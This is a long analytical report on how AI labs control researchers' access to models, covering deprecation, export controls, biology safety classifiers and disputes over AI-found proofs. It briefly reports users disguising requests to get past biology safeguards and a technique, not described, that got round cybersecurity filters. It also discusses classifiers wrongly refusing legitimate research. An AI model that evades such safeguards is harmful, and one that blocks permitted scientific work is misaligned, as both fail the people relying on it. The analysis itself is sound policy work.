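To use illustrative figures, the political scientists might spend $500 on labelling their old speeches with the new model, $2,500 on assistants to label a fresh sample by hand, and $6,000 on a month of a researcher's time to adapt the prompts and code. Their switching cost S would then be $9,000. If the project has three years left, the provider can charge up to $3,000 a year more than a rival. If the rival charges $2,000 a year, the group would pay up to about $5,000 a year before leaving.

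Most of this cost is people's time. Angermeir's team spent about $30 to $450 on computing for each study it re-ran. Groups that can't spare someone for a month are therefore the easiest to overcharge, even if their projects are small.

S/T is a ceiling for one group, not a forecast of prices. A provider usually sets one price for everybody, and if it goes too high, new users will choose a rival because they lose nothing by doing so. Many researchers can also already use several providers. In the audit, the totals for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic add up to 27,795 papers, but only 20,575 papers used any of their models, so between about a fifth and a third of these papers must have used models from at least two of the companies. OpenAI's 95% share shows that its models are popular but doesn't show that researchers are locked in to them.

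When a provider retires a snapshot, the group has to do much of the work of moving whether or not it changes provider. Suppose that switching to the provider's own newer model costs $7,000, because some of the old code still works. Leaving then costs only $2,000 more than staying, so the most the provider can overcharge falls from $3,000 to about $670 a year. But the group still has to spend the $7,000. If this happened twice in three years, it would spend $14,000, more than the $9,000 that the provider could have overcharged it. For a group like this, forced moves may well be a bigger problem than overcharging.

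The group could realistically have to change models twice in three years. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and currently lists its shutdown date as 11 December 2026, 16 months later. Codex can now do some of the migration, which should reduce the work of rewriting code, but the group still has to check that the new labels mean the same as the old ones.

A newer model may not accept the same settings either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that recent Claude models reject changes to temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Researchers have often lowered the temperature to make their results easier to repeat.

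### What the labs have promised

The labs' first answer is that they give people time to prepare. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Both periods are short compared with the time it takes to publish an academic paper. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. A researcher who submitted a paper in September could easily have received a referee's request for another experiment after the model was withdrawn.

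Notice can also be shorter than promised. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is three months later. Its policy allows faster shutdowns for safety or compliance reasons, but its list gives no such reason here. (Safeguards and governments can also cut off a model with no notice at all.)

Labs sometimes keep a model available longer when users object. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time, then retired it there in February 2026. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. A large company might do this, but few research groups could afford to reserve that much computing for one old experiment.

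Anthropic has gone furthest in preserving models. In November 2025 it promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. Keeping the weights is cheap by comparison and leaves open the option of running an old model again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment as more than other AI labs had done, but also wanted practical ways to give people access.

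Reproducing a study requires access to the model it used, so a stored model that nobody outside the company can run is no more use to a referee than a deleted one. The promise to store models also lasts only as long as the company does, and an archive would matter most after the company is gone. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

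According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and to developers who ask for it. Anthropic chose Opus 3 largely because users were fond of its character, and did not promise to do the same for later models.

The cost of keeping every retired model available may be manageable. Anthropic lists 20 retired versions of Claude. If each cost as much to run as a trillion-parameter model on rented chips, about $280,000 a year, running one copy of each around the clock would cost $5.6 million a year. The real figure could be quite different, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes and engineers would have to keep old software working. But researchers repeating an experiment don't need a model every day, so a lab could run each one for a few weeks a year at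 a fraction of that price.

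## Who can withdraw a researcher's access

When an AI lab retires a model, everyone loses access to it, usually after a few months' notice. A researcher can also lose access while others keep theirs. The lab may not serve the researcher's country, its safety filters may block the researcher's subject, or a government may order the lab to cut people off. Dong and colleagues argue that providers' access policies, prices and retirement dates determine what science people can do. The main exception is open-weight models, which researchers can keep using once they have downloaded them.

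### Countries the labs don't serve

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access only in countries on their published lists, which leave out mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US sanctions give them little choice about some of these. In September 2025, Anthropic also began refusing companies more than half owned by firms from an excluded country, wherever they operate. Yangmao AI, a site that lists free AI offers, reports that legal residents of China and several other places also cannot apply for research credits from Anthropic's AI for Science programme.

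This is awkward for international collaborations. Suppose groups in Berlin and Shanghai are studying the same proteins together. If the Berlin group does its analysis with Claude, its partners can't check or extend the work with the same model. Lending them an account would break Anthropic's terms, and the Berlin group could lose its own access. Berlin could run all the analysis, which would make Shanghai a junior partner, or both groups could use an open-weight model that each can download.

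Dong and colleagues found that 68% of language-processing papers from China since 2023 used an open-weight model, and about 56% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Their audit didn't record how researchers got access to the closed models, which may have been through foreign co-authors or resellers. Regional limits therefore don't keep these models out of Chinese research, but they do make access depend on a partner or reseller who could withdraw it. The limits are probably better at stopping people who follow the rules than people who intend harm.

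### How a filter screens a biologist's question

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Anyone in a supported country can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and only vetted organisations can use it. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026.

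The main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests for restricted tasks and the model's answers for harmful content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company built its biology classifier. Staff wrote rules that separate permitted from restricted content, used the rules to produce training examples, and trained the classifier on those examples. When the classifier detects a restricted task, the service sends the request to a less capable model, which at the time was Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either good or bad purposes. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

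Anthropic wants a margin because harmful and useful biology can look the same. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone building a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere.

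Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic says some users disguised the purpose of their work to get past its safeguards. One scientist reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus. This is Anthropic's account of its own users, and someone tired of wrongful refusals might disguise a legitimate question too. Still, the case shows why a lab can't simply trust what users tell it.

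Filters wrongly refuse many requests for each harmful one they block, because very few people want to make weapons. Suppose that ten of every million biology requests come from someone planning harm, and that a classifier catches all ten but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or 1,000 for each harmful one. A classifier with a tenth of that error rate would still block 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. A lab may reasonably accept this if missing one harmful request could lead to an epidemic, but the wrongful refusals hinder legitimate researchers.

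### What the filters cost researchers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model's use for almost all biology. An update on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the improvement Anthropic described was for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When Anthropic opened its discounted plan for scientists later that month, it still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models.

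The 85% figure doesn't show how often a working scientist gets blocked, because Anthropic gave the size of the fall but not the rate before or after it. The closest thing to a measurement of how much the filters hinder research is a benchmark comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. By this measure, the filters lower performance across science as a whole by less than one percentage point.

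An average hides differences between fields, however, because a virologist may trigger the biology filter all day while a physicist may never trigger it. For designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic published a score of 85.1% for Mythos and none for Fable. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so a protein designer may not need the strongest model, but would need permission to use a slightly weaker one without the usual filters.

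Fallbacks can also distort results. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, advises researchers to record every fallback, the exact model and the time. If a team uses Fable to sort 50,000 biology abstracts by research method and 1% of them trigger the filter, a different model would sort those 500. Most of them would probably be about viruses and toxins, so the team might conclude that virologists use unusual methods when the two models had merely sorted the abstracts differently.

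### Who gets vetted access

Life scientists apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. The Program was open only by invitation in early September, according to IntuitionLabs, but by November researchers could apply. Security teams have a separate programme. Anthropic vets organisations, so a scientist without an institution has little chance. It hasn't published how long vetting takes, and *Claude Mythos access*, the sign-up page, says only that Anthropic will notify organisations that may be eligible.

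OpenAI runs a similar scheme, in which applicants are asked to verify their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation, and to describe what they want to do. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and takes their biosafety and security controls into account. OpenAI admits in the same document that its standard safeguards "create high friction for some researchers". Large universities and drug companies can meet the scheme's conditions much more easily than a small institute that has never had a contract with OpenAI.

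Approved users also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. That could rule the model out for a hospital whose patients haven't agreed to let an outside company store their records. Anthropic is developing monitoring that runs on data kept in the customer's own systems, which would solve this problem.

Approved users can still be blocked. In a letter to a member of its cybersecurity programme, reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic said that users can use a form to report a block they think is wrong, and that its own team will review it. The letter offered no outside appeal. Anthropic's AI for Science programme puts applications for free credits through a biosecurity assessment, and its official rules make all decisions "final and binding". That rule is normal for a company giving away its own product, but it is harder to defend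 when the product is the best instrument available in a field.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could also withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown the same day, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order.

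The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one, but that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The government maintained that the danger was real. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told S&P Global that the order followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the department.

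On 26 June, Commerce let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day, after 19 days without it. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects scientists who write their own code.

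The order probably did little direct damage to research. Nobody could have built much on a model that was three days old, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable was already blocking almost all biology. The same order would do far more damage if thousands of groups had used the model for a year.

### Whether using a model is an export

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Kessler said such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Stopping access therefore involves fewer checks than restoring it through a licence.

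Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's rule, which covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

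The larger legal problem is whether a person who types a question into a model has received an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export.

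An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls a week later restored access but didn't establish whether the department could impose them again.

Nationality restrictions matter particularly to universities. Export law broadly defines a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so most doctoral students and postdocs on visas would count. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American professor could have kept Fable while half of the research group lost it. The professor would also have had to prevent shared software from passing foreign students' requests to the model, which is difficult when agents choose models in the background. Cutting off everyone's access at least spared universities these problems. As labs verify more of their users, they will be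 able to comply with such an order more easily by excluding only foreign nationals.

Companies may also restrict a model without a government order. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another AI developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government the partners' names. A scientist outside that group would have had no government decision to challenge.

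### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon used a different power when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

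The designation could reach universities with defence contracts, but probably only for their defence work. Supply-chain rules govern what the Pentagon buys and what its contractors supply, so a university that builds software for the Pentagon might have to keep Claude out of that project, while a biologist there funded by the National Institutes of Health could keep using it. The effect on grants is less clear, because purchasing rules often don't cover them, and much of the Pentagon's money for basic research reaches universities as grants. A cautious university might still ban Claude from every group with defence funding, because that is simpler than keeping projects apart.

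### Licensing pathogens and licensing models

Governments already decide who may work with the most dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The law lists the grounds for excluding people, such as a serious criminal conviction, and the regulations list the pathogens. A laboratory that is refused can appeal in writing to the department and then go to court.

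AI labs offer much less protection than this to a scientist they turn away. They write the rules, apply them and hear the complaints, and can change all three when they release the next model. But public control doesn't guarantee a fair procedure either. Commerce withdrew Fable through a confidential letter that, Anthropic says, gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The pathogen programme is a better example to follow than either Anthropic's form or the Commerce letter, mainly because applicants know the rules in advance and can appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

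The system for overseeing pathogens would need some changes to work for AI. Inspectors can visit a freezer of pathogens, but only a model's owner sees the requests made to it, and the owner has to judge them within seconds. A public body could instead license each scientist once and require AI labs to honour the licence, which would also save scientists from applying again for every new model.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes checking researchers much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. It argues that filters suit biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a dangerous design may look harmless. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and the scheme would also monitor how people use the tools. Many universities already have committees that review risky biology, so they know more about their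 researchers than an AI lab does. But the proposal wouldn't help independent scientists much, and people at little-known institutions could find that nobody accepts their institution's word.

Until some such system exists, there is a good case for letting AI labs refuse access. A company that believed its model could help somebody start an epidemic would be reckless to sell it without restrictions while waiting for a law. But the labs, however competent, are poor judges because they can compete with the researchers they are judging. Officials who license pathogen laboratories don't compete with them for discoveries, but Anthropic now has its own molecular biology laboratory and decides which other biologists may use Mythos.

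## Whether a lab can serve researchers and compete with them

A scientist with access to a strong model has to decide how much to tell it. The model is most useful when the scientist explains the whole problem, including unpublished ideas and failed attempts. But the company running the model may be looking for discoveries in the same field, and it has far more computing power than its customers and can publish within days. This is a conflict of interest even if the company never misuses anyone's work, because customers have to trust it with ideas it could gain from using.

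OpenAI combined both roles in one announcement on 1 August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) opened with the company's earlier offer of free ChatGPT to 100,000 researchers, then presented ten of its own results on long-standing open problems. Anthropic is in a similar position in biology. According to R&D World, it announced its own drug discovery programme alongside Claude Science, which it sells to drug companies. The programme targets neglected diseases that these companies wouldn't pursue, so it competes directly with few of them, but many academic groups study such diseases. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the leaders of Anthropic's life sciences work, didn't say what the company would do with any promising drug candidates.

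### How an unpublished idea could reach a lab

A lab could get an idea from its users by training a model on their conversations or by letting its agents search stored ones. Removing names would protect the users' privacy but not their ideas. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a commentary by an anonymous Belgian researcher, points out that a conversation without a name may still contain an original strategy or a sequence of lemmas.

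Staff can also learn about a project from an email or a rumour without seeing the work itself. Just knowing that somebody is close to solving a problem is valuable to a company that can afford an expensive attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $3 million and a lab gives it a 2% chance of success. The lab would expect to spend $150 million per solution, so it would probably not try. If a rumour raises that estimate to 30%, the expected cost falls to $10 million. A university mathematician who hears the same rumour gains much less, because they don't have $3 million to spend.

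Or the lab may have found the result by itself. Researchers who have read the same papers often reach the same result at about the same time, and AI models are trained on a great many papers. To a user who has spent months discussing the problem with a chatbot, independent discovery can look just like copying.

According to the Belgian commentary, using confidential drafts is a serious breach of confidentiality, but independent discovery is legitimate. The commentary treats acting on a rumour as a question of fairness, since a company can put thousands of agents to work on a small team's idea overnight.

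### The work before the Navier–Stokes proof

The biggest dispute so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth. C and D are that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

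Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most people in the field were using computer simulations to find a likely singularity and then controlling the errors. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead built an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combined them into a flow that has a singularity. However, the combined force could be rough even though each layer's force was smooth. By 2023 they had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, but only with a rough force.

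About a year before the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they showed that the Euler equations with a smooth force can break down. By 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The AI-written argument was nearly unreadable, so they planned to rewrite it before publishing.

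### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI gave its account of events in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, four days after it began training a much stronger model, it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It decided to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, it gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

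OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations can break down without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents found a solution. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

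OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Even $3 million would give 1,250 people a year of the $200-a-month Pro plan, which many academics hope to get for free.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later. The proof stands, though its origin is disputed. It shows that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity while its energy stays finite, which establishes statements C and D. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled by the solution and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. In a post collected by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, the mathematician Olga Holtz wrote that Lean verification "cannot,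 by itself, settle scientific credit".

### The dispute over authorship

OpenAI believed that the two mathematicians had also solved Navier–Stokes, and contacted them on 6 September after checking its own proof. Buckmaster spoke to Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, and described the calls in a public statement. By his account, OpenAI made two offers, and he declined both. Under the first, he and Alpöge could post their Euler result one day before OpenAI posted its Navier–Stokes proof. Under the second, Buckmaster alone could write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof after the Euler result was posted, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found the proof.

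Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and complained about Alpöge's job at Anthropic. He also says he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" when he threatened to go public.

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply. He says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and says he withdrew it on the spot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said everyone at the company had acted with integrity.

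Both accounts describe an offer for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge, so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. A company can reasonably keep a competitor's employee off its own paper. But splitting up two collaborators whose work helped prompt the project is much harder to justify, and Buckmaster had good reason to refuse.

They also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. According to OpenAI, people chose the easier problems, moved agents and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they may have managed the search closely without contributing much mathematics.

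### Whether the private sessions mattered

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or could read them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and wasn't accusing anyone. He had become suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force.

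OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live web access.

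The choice of a smooth force is weak evidence of copying, because the official problem allows one in statements C and D and OpenAI says it tried all four statements. The agents could also have learned Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method from their published papers. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a compilation of posts and reporting, notes that OpenAI described the two proofs as significantly different, while Scientific American reported that Bubeck acknowledged the methods were similar. Both descriptions could be accurate if the proofs start from the same published programme.

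OpenAI's Euler result is better evidence of independent work. Breaking the equations without a force is generally harder than breaking them with one, and Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't done it. A system that could do this probably didn't need their Euler proof, though their earlier drafts could still have helped. The pair made their breakthrough 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model and had already been using Codex, so the timing is consistent with either independent work or some help from their drafts.

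OpenAI does admit that the rumour prompted the project. That could have happened even if Buckmaster hadn't been a customer, and any company with enough computing power could have done the same. The case was also partly a contest between two AI labs. Bubeck says the mathematicians admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, although Buckmaster describes the collaboration as personal, with neither employer involved.

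The race still did some damage. Buckmaster and Alpöge published sooner than they wanted to, and Buckmaster apologised for an Euler paper he called "AI slop". OpenAI recognised their priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force. The Fields Medallists published their declaration three days later.

### Thom's question about sofic groups

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technische Universität Dresden, had already put a similar question to OpenAI in August. One of OpenAI's ten results that month was that a non-sofic group exists, which had been an open question. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if reshufflings of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes.

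The proof relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun. The Rényi Institute, a mathematical research centre in Budapest, explains how the proof used it. Kun had shown that the finite networks approximating certain groups split into well-connected parts after a small change. He and Thom then proved that a good enough approximation on a single part puts strong limits on related groups. The AI-generated argument provided a way to match the separate parts and extract one to which their theorem applied. It then used a group chosen to violate those limits, and the contradiction showed that a non-sofic group exists.

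Thom describes what followed in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. In its first announcement, OpenAI had written of "no progress" in the past decade, although the proof depended on Thom's 2019 paper with Kun. Thom complained to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, also of OpenAI. Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the wording.

Thom and a colleague had discussed these techniques with ChatGPT at length over several months, and in the same email he asked whether those conversations had entered the training data or been available to the model while it worked. Sellke answered, "that did not happen." Thom accepted this until he read OpenAI's more cautious wording about Buckmaster and Alpöge. He now regards Sellke's answer as materially misleading because it gave no evidence and didn't address the two possibilities separately.

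The case is weak evidence of copying, and Thom himself says that the model could have used his published techniques. He asked because other approaches to the problem had seemed more promising, which made the model's use of his odd. But a good search may succeed because it tries a route that experts neglect. Thom's complaint about the answer is stronger. He had turned off the use of his conversations for training on 29 June, but that setting applied only to later conversations, and users cannot check whether OpenAI follows it.

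### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

Later in September, Anthropic had a dispute of its own, over a discovery it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known kind of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic compared the pattern to CRISPR, the repeats in bacterial DNA that led to modern gene editing, though nobody yet knew what the new system did. It said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

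Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had discussed its unpublished work with Claude. In Hunt's CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

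In a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's about Navier–Stokes because it covers training as well as access, but outsiders can't check it either. Anthropic's announcement describes a single team that both trains Claude in biology and runs experiments, so keeping the transcripts from that team, if Anthropic does so, matters a great deal.

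Independent discovery is quite plausible. Anyone can search the public collections of DNA, and two groups that look for repeats near the same family of enzymes may well notice the same repeat. If Mestre is right that people steered the search, the agents' independence would be less impressive, but that wouldn't show that the scientists had learned anything from his team.

The claim of a discovery also annoyed biologists who had no stake in the dispute. One of them wrote, in a widely shared post, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. By that standard, the more important half of the discovery may still be left for the Copenhagen team to make. But Anthropic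 has already made the first half much less novel, whether or not it saw their work. Mestre says he will stop using Claude.

### What happened to sellers on Amazon

Nobody has measured whether researchers work differently when their AI supplier competes with them. The nearest evidence comes from online marketplaces, whose owners see what sells and can then offer the same product.

*Competing with Complementors* (Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, 2018) examined how Amazon competes with the independent sellers on its site, using more than 160,000 of their products. Within ten months, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of those products itself. It tended to pick successful products and avoid those that took sellers a lot of effort. Customers gained from cheaper shipping, and demand for the products rose, but the affected sellers became less likely to expand their business on Amazon.

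*Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen Wen and Feng Zhu, 2019) found a similar retreat among Android app developers. When Google seemed likely to enter a category, developers did less to improve their apps in that category and charged more for them. They moved some effort to apps that Google didn't threaten, which may have prevented wasteful duplication. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Jens Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite. After Google Photos launched, makers of other photography apps released more major updates, probably because the launch drew users' attention to the whole category.

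Scientists could respond either way. Mestre decided to leave Claude, much as the sellers retreated. Thom did the opposite in August, when he and Kun wrote a paper applying the ideas behind a key step of OpenAI's proof. A mathematician might also keep using the model but withhold their best ideas. The model would then be less useful to them, and nothing in the public record would show the change.

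A seller on Amazon can keep selling after Amazon offers the same product, whereas scientists depend on being first. Still, being second is less disastrous than many of them fear. *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein's study of races between structural biologists, found that the losing papers received about 45% of the two competing papers' combined citations. Biologists surveyed expected losing to be worse than it was. But those losers had mostly finished similar projects at about the same time as another human team. A doctoral student could do much worse if an AI lab answered their question when they were halfway through a thesis.

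The Amazon research also doesn't show that the company used sellers' private data, since it could have picked many of the same products from public rankings and reviews. In 2022 the European Commission addressed the concern about private data by accepting Amazon's promise not to use sellers' non-public data in its own retail business. An independent trustee checks whether Amazon keeps that promise. None of the researchers in these disputes had a comparable safeguard.

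### Who holds the evidence

Different records would answer different parts of these disputes, and the labs hold most of them.

| Record | What it could establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Whether staff or agents opened a user's conversations | The AI lab |
| Training records | Whether a conversation, or data derived from it, went into a model | The AI lab |
| Agents' prompts and messages | When the search began, what people suggested and where the method came from | The AI lab |
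| Account settings and conversation history | What the user disclosed and whether the lab could train on it | The lab and the user |
| Dated drafts and Lean files | What the user had proved, and when | The user |

Users can therefore establish their own priority much more easily than they can show what a lab did. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, whose post Torres also collected, noted that Lean files now act as timestamps in disputes over who was first. The files helped Buckmaster and Alpöge establish their Euler result, but couldn't show what influenced OpenAI's model.

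TNW lists the facts that would help most with Navier–Stokes: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether it will release the agents' logs. Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant datasets and saved versions of its model, and to explain what it means by "de-identified data derived from usage". OpenAI's offer to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts was useful, but prompts wouldn't reveal what the model had learned in training. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that when OpenAI released its mathematics manuscripts in October, only ten of the proofs came with prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts.

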